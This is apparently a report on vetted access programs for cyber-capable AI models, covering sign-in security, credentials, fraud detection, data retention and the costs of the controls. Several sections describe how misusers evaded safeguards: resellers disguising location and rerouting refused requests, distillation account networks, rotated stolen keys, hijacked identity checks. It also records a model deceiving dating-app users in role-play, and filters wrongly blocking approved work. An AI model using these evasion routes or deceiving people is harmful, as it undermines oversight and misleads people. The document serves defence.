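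Customers can't assign the cybersecurity program to the default workspace that every Console account starts with. Access to that workspace depends on each person's role in the organization, not on a member list, so an administrator couldn't restrict it to the red team. OpenAI likewise excludes default API projects. Both companies also want each customer to keep approved work separate from its own customers' traffic.

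Anthropic recommends using a separate workspace, role or cloud account for each tier, and not granting access to employees whose work doesn't involve security. OpenAI's tiers are less cleanly separated. OpenAI says that on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, an employee with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals if the employer also has approval for Daybreak Red.

### Why the login is the weak point

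The developer vets a customer once, so anyone who later steals the customer's login gains the approved access. Biometric Update describes OpenAI's hardware-key rule as protection for logins after the identity check.

Seat caps limit how many logins a thief could steal. If each login had a 1% chance of theft in a year (an invented figure), an organization with 25 users would have a 22% chance of losing at least one, and an organization with 75 users would have a 53% chance. Halving the number of users helps less than cutting each login's chance of theft to a tenth, which would lower the larger organization's risk to about 7%.

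### How phishing-resistant sign-in works

Passwords and text-message codes fail because a person can type them into the wrong website. A tester who follows a link to a convincing copy of the login page enters both, and the criminals running the copy use them on the real site seconds later. Phishing-resistant sign-in replaces the typed secret with a cryptographic exchange. With a physical security key, it works like this:

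1. When the owner registers the key, the developer's server sends the browser a random value, called a challenge, and the domain name the login is for.
2. The browser compares that domain with the address of the page. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives the example of a page at login.example.com, which can register a credential for example.com but not for other.com.
3. The security key creates a linked pair of codes. It keeps the private one and sends the server the public one.
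4. At each later sign-in, the server sends a new challenge. The browser adds the address of the page, the owner touches the key, and the key signs the result with its private code.
5. The server uses the public code to check the signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it has just sent and that the address is its own.

On the fake site, the browser won't let the page use a credential that belongs to the real domain, and the key has no credential for the fake one, so a tester who is fooled still has none to give away. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, quotes a draft NIST definition that requires phishing protection to work "without reliance on the vigilance of the subscriber".

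Security key maker Yubico's *NIST SP 800-63-4* describes the two methods of phishing resistance that NIST recognizes. Verifier name binding ties the response to the site's name, as in the steps above. Channel binding ties it to the particular encrypted connection. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* refers to phishing resistance as a requirement at the highest of its three sign-in levels.

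None of this protects the session after sign-in. Malicious software on the tester's laptop could copy the token that keeps the browser logged in, or send requests from the laptop itself. Shorter sessions limit how long a copied token works, and Anthropic's requirement that red teams use devices the organization controls should make infection less likely.

### OpenAI's hardware-key rule

Individuals with Daybreak access need a physical security key and must turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, the setting disables passwords, emailed and texted codes, and recovery by email, and shortens sessions. The user needs two secure sign-in methods, at least one of which works across devices.

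OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced in April that individuals using its most permissive cyber models would need the setting it describes from 1 June. OpenAI later set 1 September as the date for requiring a physical key, and Yubico (2026) announced that day that the requirement was in force. In August OpenAI was still giving existing users the 1 September date, but its current rule gave them until 1 October. It probably applied the rule to new applicants first and allowed existing users another month. Both dates have now passed, and users who don't comply fall back to standard access.

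OpenAI requires one of the two sign-in methods to be a physical key, but the other can be a passkey (the same kind of credential) stored in a password manager that copies it between devices. An attacker who took over the password manager might sign in without the physical key. OpenAI hasn't said whether it checks which method a Daybreak user signed in with. Registering two physical keys avoids the problem.

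Organizations follow a different rule. In April OpenAI allowed them to attest that they had phishing-resistant sign-in as part of single sign-on, which lets employees log in through their employer's service. It now requires Daybreak Red customers to enforce single sign-on in every workspace or organization where they use that tier. Single sign-on is only as resistant to phishing as the employer's service, and OpenAI said in June that administrators could not enforce multi-factor sign-in through OpenAI's settings. OpenAI therefore checks individual users' keys more closely than organizations' sign-in.

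Anthropic's rule covers organizations and doesn't name a physical key, so a passkey that syncs between devices may satisfy it.

| Customer | How people sign in | How software connects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Passkeys or security keys, including at least one physical key | No Daybreak limit on key lifetime published |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red organizations | Enforced single sign-on | API key from an enabled project; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber by default |
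| Anthropic, Defense Access | Multi-factor sign-in; phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | API keys that expire within seven days; none from 15 December |
| Anthropic, Red Team and Specialized Access | Phishing-resistant sign-in, with single sign-on for Specialized | No API keys in the Console |

### Short-lived credentials for software

A hardware security key needs a person to touch it, and no one is there to do that when a program runs overnight. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that these keys are especially inconvenient for automated software pipelines. Programs have traditionally used API keys instead, which need no sign-in.

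Expiry limits how long a stolen key works. A seven-day key copied at a random moment has three and a half days left on average, which is still enough time for a serious attack. Expiry also helps when someone leaves. A workspace API key keeps working after the customer removes the person who created it, so a former tester with a copy could go on using it until it expires. Personal keys stop working shortly after their owner loses access to the workspace.

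For the two higher tiers, Anthropic's rule that keys be replaced weekly isn't quite consistent with the Console's ban on API keys. Console customers must follow the ban, which is stricter, and the weekly rule may apply to customers who connect another way.

Anthropic recommends that Defense Access customers move to short-lived workload credentials before 15 December. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how a program gets them. The customer's cloud service or other identity provider gives the program a signed token as proof of its identity. The program sends the token to Anthropic, which checks the signature and compares the token's details with a rule the administrator has written. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token for a service account, and the program renews that token before it expires.

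The administrator can set the access token's lifetime from 60 seconds to 24 hours. The default is one hour, and the guided setup suggests ten minutes. The token also can't last longer than twice the time remaining on the identity token, or 60 seconds if that is longer. An identity token with five minutes left yields an access token of at most ten minutes, even if the rule allows an hour. By default, Anthropic accepts each identity token with a unique ID only once, so a thief can't reuse a captured copy.

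Separate service accounts also give customers a clearer record. Each program can have its own account, and Anthropic logs every exchange and request against it, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). When programs share an API key, nobody can tell which one sent a request.

The method depends on the customer's identity provider. An attacker who controls that provider, or the machine where an approved program runs, can keep requesting new tokens. A badly written rule can also admit too many programs, such as any whose name begins with a certain word. An old API key left in a program's settings takes precedence over the new method, so a program could keep using the key after its team believes it has switched. Anthropic tells customers to remove the old key everywhere it is set, confirm that the program uses the new credentials,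 and then delete the key.

OpenAI offers a similar exchange, but its Daybreak instructions still have customers use an API key from the enabled project. For GPT-6 Cyber, the list of approved network addresses partly makes up for this, because a copied key won't work from the thief's own connection.

### Lost keys and account recovery

If support staff could restore access, an attacker could get around strong sign-in by claiming to have lost the key, so OpenAI doesn't let its staff do this. They can explain the recovery options but can't reset a password, remove the security setting, or add or delete a sign-in method. A user who loses one key can sign in with another, but one who loses them all needs a single-use recovery key saved at enrolment.

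OpenAI unlocks the account 48 hours after the user enters a valid recovery key. It hasn't explained the wait in detail, but the delay should give the real owner time to notice if a thief has found the recovery keys. The owner can replace them, which cancels the old ones, though OpenAI doesn't say whether this also stops a recovery already under way. The delay also means that a researcher who loses every sign-in key during an attack on their own systems will be locked out for two days. One who has also lost the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

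Recovery keys can be copied, like passwords. Anyone who photographs a printed list of them and waits out the 48 hours can get around the physical key, so the list needs as much protection as the key. It should also be stored separately, because a thief could otherwise take both at once.

An organization with single sign-on usually replaces lost keys itself, so a caller who persuades its help desk to register a new key can sign in as a vetted tester. A company could apply two-party authorization by having the tester's manager confirm the request for a new key in person or on a known phone number.

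### What ends or suspends access

Individuals can lose Daybreak approval if they turn off Advanced Account Security, have no qualifying physical key on the account, or no longer have an eligible paid plan. Starting account recovery doesn't remove approval by itself. Someone whose only physical key is lost, broken, or stolen should register a replacement as soon as they can sign in. A broken key should stay on the account until the replacement is registered, but deleting a stolen key immediately is probably worth the risk of losing approval.

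This rule also works against a thief who hijacks an approved account. Turning off Advanced Account Security would bring back password sign-in and email recovery, making the account easier for the thief to keep, but the account could lose its Daybreak approval.

A user who loses approval over account security doesn't regain it automatically by correcting the fault. They have to verify their identity again, and OpenAI may refuse the new application. Employers can cause this problem unintentionally, because OpenAI may disable Advanced Account Security if an account later comes under an enterprise's management. The employee would then have to get access through the organization.

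Anthropic's suspensions over a setting or a seat cap end once an administrator fixes the cause. But if Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion.

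## Finding fake, shared, stolen and resold accounts

Vetting establishes who a customer is when they apply. The customer may later sell the account, share the login, have a key stolen or start work they didn't describe in the application. Other people avoid vetting by opening ordinary accounts under false names. Developers therefore keep monitoring accounts after opening or approving them.

In a May 2026 case, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed to find mutations that help the chikungunya virus spread and evade the immune system. According to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*, Anthropic traced the request to a reseller, a business that obtains and resells access to models. The reseller served dozens of life scientists in a country where Anthropic offers no service. It disguised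 its location and used a channel on which Anthropic kept no record of the content.

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay. The operator returned within days under new identities, and within weeks the virus work had resumed, with Claude editing the write-ups. The filter had worked, but it caught only one request, and Anthropic had to investigate the account to find the dozens of people behind it.

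### Linked accounts

The largest known networks of false accounts were built for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Individual requests from these networks often look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

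Investigators therefore look for signs that the same group runs several accounts. Anthropic found that accounts it attributes to the Chinese developer DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. It also compared network addresses and the technical data attached to requests. For Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, that data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies sometimes confirmed seeing the same people on their own services.

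None of these signs is enough alone. Colleagues in one office share a network address, and a company may pay for many accounts with one card. Unrelated accounts can also match by chance. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion possible pairs, so if one unrelated pair in a billion matched, it would wrongly link 500 pairs. Combining several signs reduces false matches, and a person should review the remaining matches before anyone loses an account.

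The volume of requests from each account is a less reliable sign. At its peak, a campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic, 2026). That is up to about 860 per account, which is a lot for a person but could look like busy software. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts. Spread evenly, that is between five and six a day from each account, fewer than many ordinary users send, so a limit on each account would not have stopped it.

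Linking accounts also helps when the harm isn't visible in any one conversation. Anthropic found a China-based studio using Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people who had been told the service was fully human. The instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, and the deception was apparent only from the whole operation. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

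Fraudsters have also targeted programs meant for trusted groups. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, which it said people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. A program that loosens safeguards for vetted researchers is an even more valuable target.

### Stolen keys

Links between accounts reveal little about a stolen key, because the account and its owner are genuine. Anthropic describes criminals affiliated with ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They took an AI key from a victim's systems and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media, rotating them so that the campaign's traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

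A thief who steals a key can sell it or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and investigators will at first suspect the owner. The seven-day limit on keys for approved cybersecurity customers would have cut the three-week theft short, unless the thief could also get the replacement key.

The main clue is a sudden change in what an account does. If a hospital's security team normally asks about suspicious emails during working hours, and its account starts probing a retailer's website overnight, someone should call the hospital. This clue is much weaker for an approved penetration-testing firm, because its normal work is breaking into systems and its targets change with every client. If each client confirmed its domains before a test, monitoring software could check the firm's requests against them.

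Some resold accounts are stolen from honest customers. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude. Buyers instead got a different model and software that stole their real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Criminals can also hijack an identity check. Anthropic found a criminal group that directed people to a lookalike site, let them complete a genuine identity check through it, and captured the verified session. The group also stockpiled verified accounts. These schemes seem to have targeted financial exchanges and online marketplaces, but an AI provider that relies on the same kind of check has the same weakness.

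The same group later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. All of them failed, but the group obtained customers' keys from at least one AI vendor. Monitoring can also miss intruders who succeed, as it did with the contractors who reached Mythos Preview.

### Automatic flags and human review

Software has to screen the traffic first because there is too much for people to read. Most of its warnings will be false even if it is accurate. Suppose 10,000 customers have vetted accounts and criminals misuse ten of them in a given month. If the software flags 90% of the misused accounts and 2% of the honest ones, it produces about 209 flags, of which nine are real. Suspending every flagged account would therefore suspend about 200 honest customers.

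Anthropic therefore requires human review of automatic safety flags by default in its Cyber Verification Program. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support this review, so Anthropic currently offers the program there only to organizations it has exempted from data retention. In practice, these are customers it trusts enough to do without the review.

Reviewers can often tell that an account is fake more easily than they can tell what its user intends. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served a weapons program. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, called such cases "incredibly nuanced", as quoted in The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*.

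Anthropic banned the users in the five biology cases it published but acknowledged that it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Some of them had concealed their location, which broke Anthropic's rules regardless of their purpose. An honest scientist in a supported country who asked similar questions would be harder to judge. Anthropic concluded that it would need evidence about the account and the institution, and a record of past use, to give such people safe access.

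### Why providers want to keep the logs

A filter decides immediately and doesn't need to store the conversation, but a reviewer needs it to see whether a flagged request was one step in an attack or part of a training course. Stored records also let the provider search for newly discovered methods of misuse. They can show that a suspected customer did nothing wrong, as well as confirm misuse.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' platforms. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned customers that they could not opt out and that this overrode any zero-retention agreement, under which the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers. Anthropic said it would not use the data to train models.

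Less than three months later Anthropic dropped the blanket requirement, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It kept retention as the normal condition for its cybersecurity program. Anthropic now makes the following arrangements:

| Customer in the program | What happens to the data |
|---|---|
| Most customers | Anthropic retains it so that it can look for misuse |
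| Organization with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos | Zero retention on every model in the program, but only for internal use |
| Company offering an approved defensive product to others | Anthropic retains it |
| Eligible organization, once Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is generally available | The organization stores it in cloud systems it controls |

An exemption makes most sense for a customer whose data is unusually sensitive and whose own staff can investigate. The risk is that the provider must decide in advance whom to trust. The reseller that served the virus researchers used a zero-retention channel, so an exemption protected the people Anthropic most needed to investigate. Refusing exemptions to customers who serve outside users reduces that risk, provided customers are honest about whom they serve.

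Anthropic has given few technical details of customer-held storage. It should work well when a bank's key is stolen, because the bank wants the thief caught and so has reason to hand over the records. It would work much less well with a front company, which would hold the evidence against itself. To apply separation of duties to the customer's own records, a provider could require storage that prevents the customer from altering or deleting them for a fixed period, and treat missing records as grounds for suspension.

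In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which CX Today describes as a way to monitor for safety without retaining prompts and answers. If it works as intended, the software can still flag an attack as it happens. What the system saves would determine whether a person could later check a disputed flag or search old traffic for a newly discovered pattern.

If a provider keeps records for only 30 days and discovers a campaign 90 days after it began, it has already lost the first 60 days of evidence, unless earlier flags caused someone to save it. Retention also captures data from people who never agreed to it. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, while those customers thought they were using a different company's model. The requests included an engineer's live passwords and data from a Russian government agency linked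 to the defence ministry.

### What the threat reports count

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on fraudulent networks. Both the figures and the attributions to particular companies come from Anthropic itself.

| Whom Anthropic holds responsible | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Published February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
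| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 5,380 in one network | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Not stated | Over 12.1 million |

In February, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Separately, Anthropic found one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with traffic from unrelated customers.

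Fortune (2026) reasonably treated the February figures as an allegation. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the same announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It has given reasons for its attributions but has not released the account records that would let outsiders check them. However, its rivals have described similar activity. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025 and that Google published its own report this year.

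The totals rose steeply between the two reports, with DeepSeek's going from 150,000 over an unstated period to 12.1 million in two weeks. Some of the increase could come from better detection, but the published figures don't show how much.

The counts include only abuse that Anthropic found. A provider could estimate the rest by comparing two independent ways of finding it. Suppose monitoring identifies 200 abusive accounts and tips from other companies identify 50, including 20 that monitoring had already found. Monitoring then seems to catch about 40% of abusive accounts, which suggests a total of 500. The provider would know about 230 of them. The true total would be higher if tips mostly concern conspicuous accounts that monitoring also finds easily. No developer has published an estimate of this kind.

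Encouragingly, none of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report appears to involve Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. The report covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biology, from December 2025 to August 2026. Every case involved the Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models except one distillation case. Anthropic says it saw no distillation attempts against either Mythos model, so that case presumably involved Fable 5, which anyone could use.

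That fits the view that vetting keeps attackers away from the strongest model, but it is weak evidence. Mythos had few customers. Fable 5, which had strong filters and no vetting, also had almost no published cases, and it was available for only about nine weeks of the nine months. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. Mythos Preview had unauthorized users in April, although Anthropic found no malicious activity on it.

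A better measure would be the share of vetted accounts that a provider later suspended for misuse, compared with the share of similar unvetted accounts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published these figures for its cybersecurity program, and no public study compares misuse with and without identity checks. A fair comparison would be hard because people who agree to show a passport differ from those who refuse. A provider could make a fairer one by introducing the check for randomly chosen new accounts first and comparing them with the other new accounts over the following months.

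### Resold access and open models

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. Officials said attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Anyone can download and run the weights of an open (or open-weight) model, so no provider can close the user's account.

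The NCSC based its warning on incidents that organizations had reported to it, but didn't say how many there were or what proportions of attackers used resold access and open models. The security firm Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running the automated tools on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The tools began as software for legitimate penetration testing, so some of those machines may belong to honest testers, and the count doesn't show which models they used.

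Attackers can do a lot with open models. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike told a conference in November that his company was tracking dozens of groups that let AI agents make decisions. He said even older models such as DeepSeek's were effective with the right supporting software. In one attack on an Argentine healthcare organization, which Johnson also describes, the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes of receiving very basic instructions.

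The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new capabilities, but mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the activity is also noisy and so easy to detect, although future tools might be stealthier. For attacks like these, closing an account at a frontier developer probably delays the attacker no longer than it takes to install another model.

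Displacement matters less for abilities that open models lack. Criminals pay for resold access and steal keys even though open models are free, which suggests they see a difference in quality or convenience. The group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model evidently saw one too. Some displaced users go to another commercial provider instead. When Claude refused a request, the virus researchers' reseller automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model.

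Fraudulent accounts can also help improve the models that attackers move to. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers it collected to help train its Qwen models. In Anthropic's own experiments, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied conversations contained little on those subjects, and it did not inherit Claude's safeguards. If these claims are right, stopping a distillation network has a benefit that outlasts the ban.

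### Responding to a suspicious account

A provider that suspects misuse can start by limiting what the account can do while it investigates. The NCSC advises organizations under attack from AI agents to limit requests from each account, API key and signed-in session, and to slow sign-ups that use disposable email services, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This advice also suits model providers, whose sign-up pages face the same kind of automated abuse. These limits slow heavy users such as the Alibaba network more than the thousands of less active accounts in Moonshot's network.

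Limits on content are more precise. In its biology cases, Anthropic also refused requests, used weaker models and monitored more closely, according to The Tribune. For a vetted security customer, the provider could restore the standard safeguards and leave the ordinary service running. A hospital could then keep its billing software working while a reviewer checked whether a tester or a thief had sent the unusual requests.

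The provider can also ask the user to prove their identity again. Anthropic says an identity prompt may appear as part of "routine platform integrity checks". To catch someone who has bought an account, the provider has to compare the new face and document with those of the original applicant, because otherwise the buyer can pass with their own passport. This requires the provider or its supplier to keep identity records for as long as the account has special access, which reduces users' privacy.

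Suspending an account stops its misuse but also alerts the operator. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts. Anthropic learned more from MiniMax's campaign, which it detected in progress. The company reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Watching for a few days lets a provider map a whole network and close it at once. Letting the misuse continue that long may be worthwhile when the operator is copying answers, but not when someone is breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

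Banned accounts are cheap to replace unless each new one requires a different person. At invented prices of $2 per account and $50 per person willing to pass an identity check, 5,000 accounts would cost $10,000 and 5,000 people would cost $250,000. Even $250,000 is less than a fifth of a cent for each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. An identity check alone would not have priced out a large company, though finding 5,000 willing people is slow and any of them might reveal the scheme. A criminal who needs only one account would pay $50. The evidence required for offensive tiers, such as accreditation, is much harder to buy.

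When a key is stolen, the provider should disable it and warn the owner, who can then keep using the account with a new key. The owner also needs to find out how the thief got the key, because the new one may be stored in the same place.

Providers can share what they learn about these accounts. Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as network addresses, with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. This is the best available defense against a reseller that switches to a competitor after being refused. Sharing the names of banned customers would be more effective but also more dangerous, because one company's mistake could lock someone out of every frontier model. A provider that receives a name should investigate and decide for itself.

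People whom Anthropic has banned can appeal through a form, and its Safeguards team may look into why it disabled the account. Anthropic says they have to sign in to the banned account to reach the form. This keeps strangers from appealing in someone else's name, but it could shut out an owner whose login a thief has changed. If the provider kept the conversations, a reviewer deciding the appeal can reread them and ask the customer to explain. Under zero retention, the customer may have the only copy, and to get the account back would have to disclose the material they had arranged to keep private.

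## What the controls cost legitimate users and staff

Most people a vetting program turns away are probably honest, because honest applicants greatly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people apply for restricted access and 100 of them are malicious. If the developer refuses 90% of the malicious applicants and 3% of the legitimate ones, it turns away 90 malicious people and 2,997 legitimate ones, so about 97% of the people it refuses are legitimate.

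### Restricting fewer abilities

The ratio of honest to malicious applicants refused is f(1 − p) / cp, where p is the share of applicants who are malicious, c is the share of malicious applicants the developer refuses, and f is the share of honest applicants it refuses by mistake. Catching more attackers would barely lower the ratio, since a developer that caught all 100 would still refuse about 30 honest people for each one. Halving f would halve the ratio. Doubling p would roughly halve it too, and a developer can raise p by restricting only the abilities that attackers want most.

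| Ability restricted (illustrative) | Applicants | Malicious applicants | Malicious refused | Legitimate refused | Legitimate refused per malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All security work | 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 2,997 | 33 |
| Writing exploits | 5,000 | 80 | 72 | 148 | 2 |
| Attacking critical systems | 200 | 20 | 18 | 5 | 0.3 |

If the developer restricts only exploit writing, 95,000 people no longer need to apply, which saves them about 7,900 hours at five minutes per identity check. But 20 malicious people also get ordinary security help without a check.

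Whether 33 honest refusals are too many depends on the harm they prevent. In the earlier illustration of access tiers, the harm from helping a malicious user was 10 times the benefit of helping an honest user for known flaws, and 1,000 times for exploits. Under those assumptions, refusing 33 honest people to stop one attacker does more harm than it prevents for known flaws, but far less for exploits. Refused applicants can still use the ordinary model, so they lose less when it can already do most of their work.

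### Waiting for approval

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter on AI-powered defense, in which they described a narrow "defenders' window" for strengthening security before AI-powered attacks become more sophisticated (Otto 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*). If they are right, a defender who waits three weeks for access loses part of that window.

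The target decision times don't cover the whole wait. According to Anthropic, customers who use Claude through a cloud provider get the Mythos models about five business days after approval. A Defense Access customer on Google Cloud would therefore wait about nine days instead of two, and a Red Team customer at least three weeks. A direct customer whose application fails because of a broken link would wait about 11 days if every review met its target: two for the first decision, seven before it could reapply, and two for the second decision.

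The lower tier that Anthropic grants during a review makes the wait easier for an incident responder than for a penetration tester.

### Blocks after approval

Safeguards still block approved customers, sometimes by mistake. Anthropic warns members of its cybersecurity program that its filters may block work their tier allows. In a September email to one approved user, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting suspected mistakes and said its team would review the specific block.

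OpenAI's customers can have trouble working out why a request failed. According to OpenAI, a system-level control may block, slow or reroute a request, or the model may decline to help. The customer may also have made a setup error. For instance, API customers using GPT-6.1 Terra have to select Daybreak explicitly in each request; otherwise the standard safeguards apply. An ordinary answer doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on, so a tester may discover the error only when the model refuses something.

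Customers can ask support to look into a block, but OpenAI tells them not to send exploit targets or confidential third-party data unless it asks for them. This protects the customers' clients, but it also means that a tester can't begin with the evidence most likely to show that the work was legitimate.

Neither company publishes how often it wrongly blocks approved customers. In 2025 Anthropic said false positives in its biological filters were inevitable but expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It later diverted 85% fewer biology requests from Fable 5, which suggests it had come to think most of the earlier diversions were unnecessary.

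A refusal burdens the user less if it includes a next step. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that when Claude Code declined to discuss the worm that targeted it, the refusal message linked to the verification program, and the author applied through that link.

### Countries and platforms left out

OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and can't approve applicants where it is unavailable. In August OpenAI was also tightening access for high-risk organizations and jurisdictions, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. A hospital in an excluded country faces the same attackers as one elsewhere, but it can't gain access by supplying better evidence about itself.

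RUSI argues that such exclusions, and the sudden loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, will push other countries to use open models and build their own. It notes that Singapore's national AI program builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Moving to these models would give defenders some protection against losing access without warning. It would also reduce the benefit of vetting, because a developer can't monitor people who have stopped using its models.

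Customers can also be excluded because of how they buy access. Under an earlier version of its program, Anthropic told applicants that it excluded customers who reached Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Google Cloud customers can now apply, but Bedrock customers still can't unless they have a data retention exemption. OpenAI was also concerned about platforms run by other companies, where it can see less about who is using its models and why, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026).

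Some employees may be unable to qualify for individual access from OpenAI with their work accounts. Individual access requires Advanced Account Security, which OpenAI doesn't offer on enterprise-managed accounts or accounts linked to an email domain that an employer has claimed. A researcher with such an account would have to persuade their employer to apply as an organization or use a personal account, where the employer can't supervise the work.

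### Small firms and independent researchers

A fixed amount of paperwork takes more time per tester at a small firm. If a Red Team application takes 20 hours to prepare (an assumed figure), that works out to 16 minutes per tester for a team of 75 and almost seven hours per tester for a team of three. Large firms are also more likely to already have the accreditation and audit reports.

Independent researchers can't use the program to develop exploits, because Anthropic limits them to Defense Access. A bug bounty hunter could try to get around this by registering a company and earning a CVE credit in its name, which exempts a firm from the one-year registration rule. They would still have to meet the security requirements, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval.

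The equipment is a smaller expense. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI's hardware-key rule for individuals doesn't require a particular brand. Yubico sells OpenAI users a discounted pair. Two keys would cost $100 at an assumed $50 each. That is little for a company, but it could matter to an unpaid open-source maintainer in a poor country, who may also have to pay for shipping. Anthropic also requires individuals to have a paid plan, and customers on its Pro plan have to buy usage credits to run the Mythos models.

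### Errors in identity checks

The 3% error rate in the opening example may be too low if the program relies on remote identity checks. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 3,991 people whom the US General Services Administration (GSA) recruited to try five commercial systems between August 2023 and April 2024. Participants used their own phones to photograph an identity card and take a selfie, and repeated this for each system in random order. Every rejection of a genuine participant counted as an error, whether it came from the photograph, the document check, the face match or the check that a live person was present.

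| System (code name) | Genuine people rejected | Differences between groups beyond the margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Fewer rejections of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants |
| Dingo | 15.8% | More rejections of Black participants and people with darker skin |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

If the developer in the opening example wrongly refused 10.5% of honest applicants, the rate of the best system GSA tested, it would turn away about 10,490 of them, or 117 for each malicious applicant it refused. But GSA counted only one attempt on each system, whereas Anthropic lets people try several times. If failures were independent, a second attempt would cut the rate from 10.5% to about 1.1%. Retrying helps someone who took a blurry photograph more than someone whose document the software can't read.

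Fatima and colleagues left out people who abandoned the study, who may have found the technology harder to use, so the true error rates could be higher. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 participants, so differences for that group were harder to detect. Three other systems came close to the limit for that group. The study also didn't measure how well the systems caught fraud. Because it concealed the vendors' names, readers can't tell whether Persona, which checks documents for Anthropic and OpenAI, was among them.

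A 2019 NIST study of 189 face-matching algorithms found that false matches, in which the software mistakes two people for the same person, were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. The gap varied widely, and some algorithms developed in Asia showed no gap between Asian and white faces. A false match lets an impostor through, so the selfie check gives people in the affected groups less protection if their passports are stolen. Tests on random pairs of faces probably understate the danger, because a thief can choose a document whose photograph looks like them.

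False rejections, by contrast, depend strongly on picture quality, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. Examples include poor lighting on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. Better instructions and a retry can fix much of this. False matches occur even in excellent photographs, partly because the software may have learned from too few faces of a particular group. The software has also improved since 2019. A chart by Grother, the NIST scientist who led that study, shows lasting gains in one company's algorithms from 2017 to 2026 and includes a warning about the risk of using old versions.

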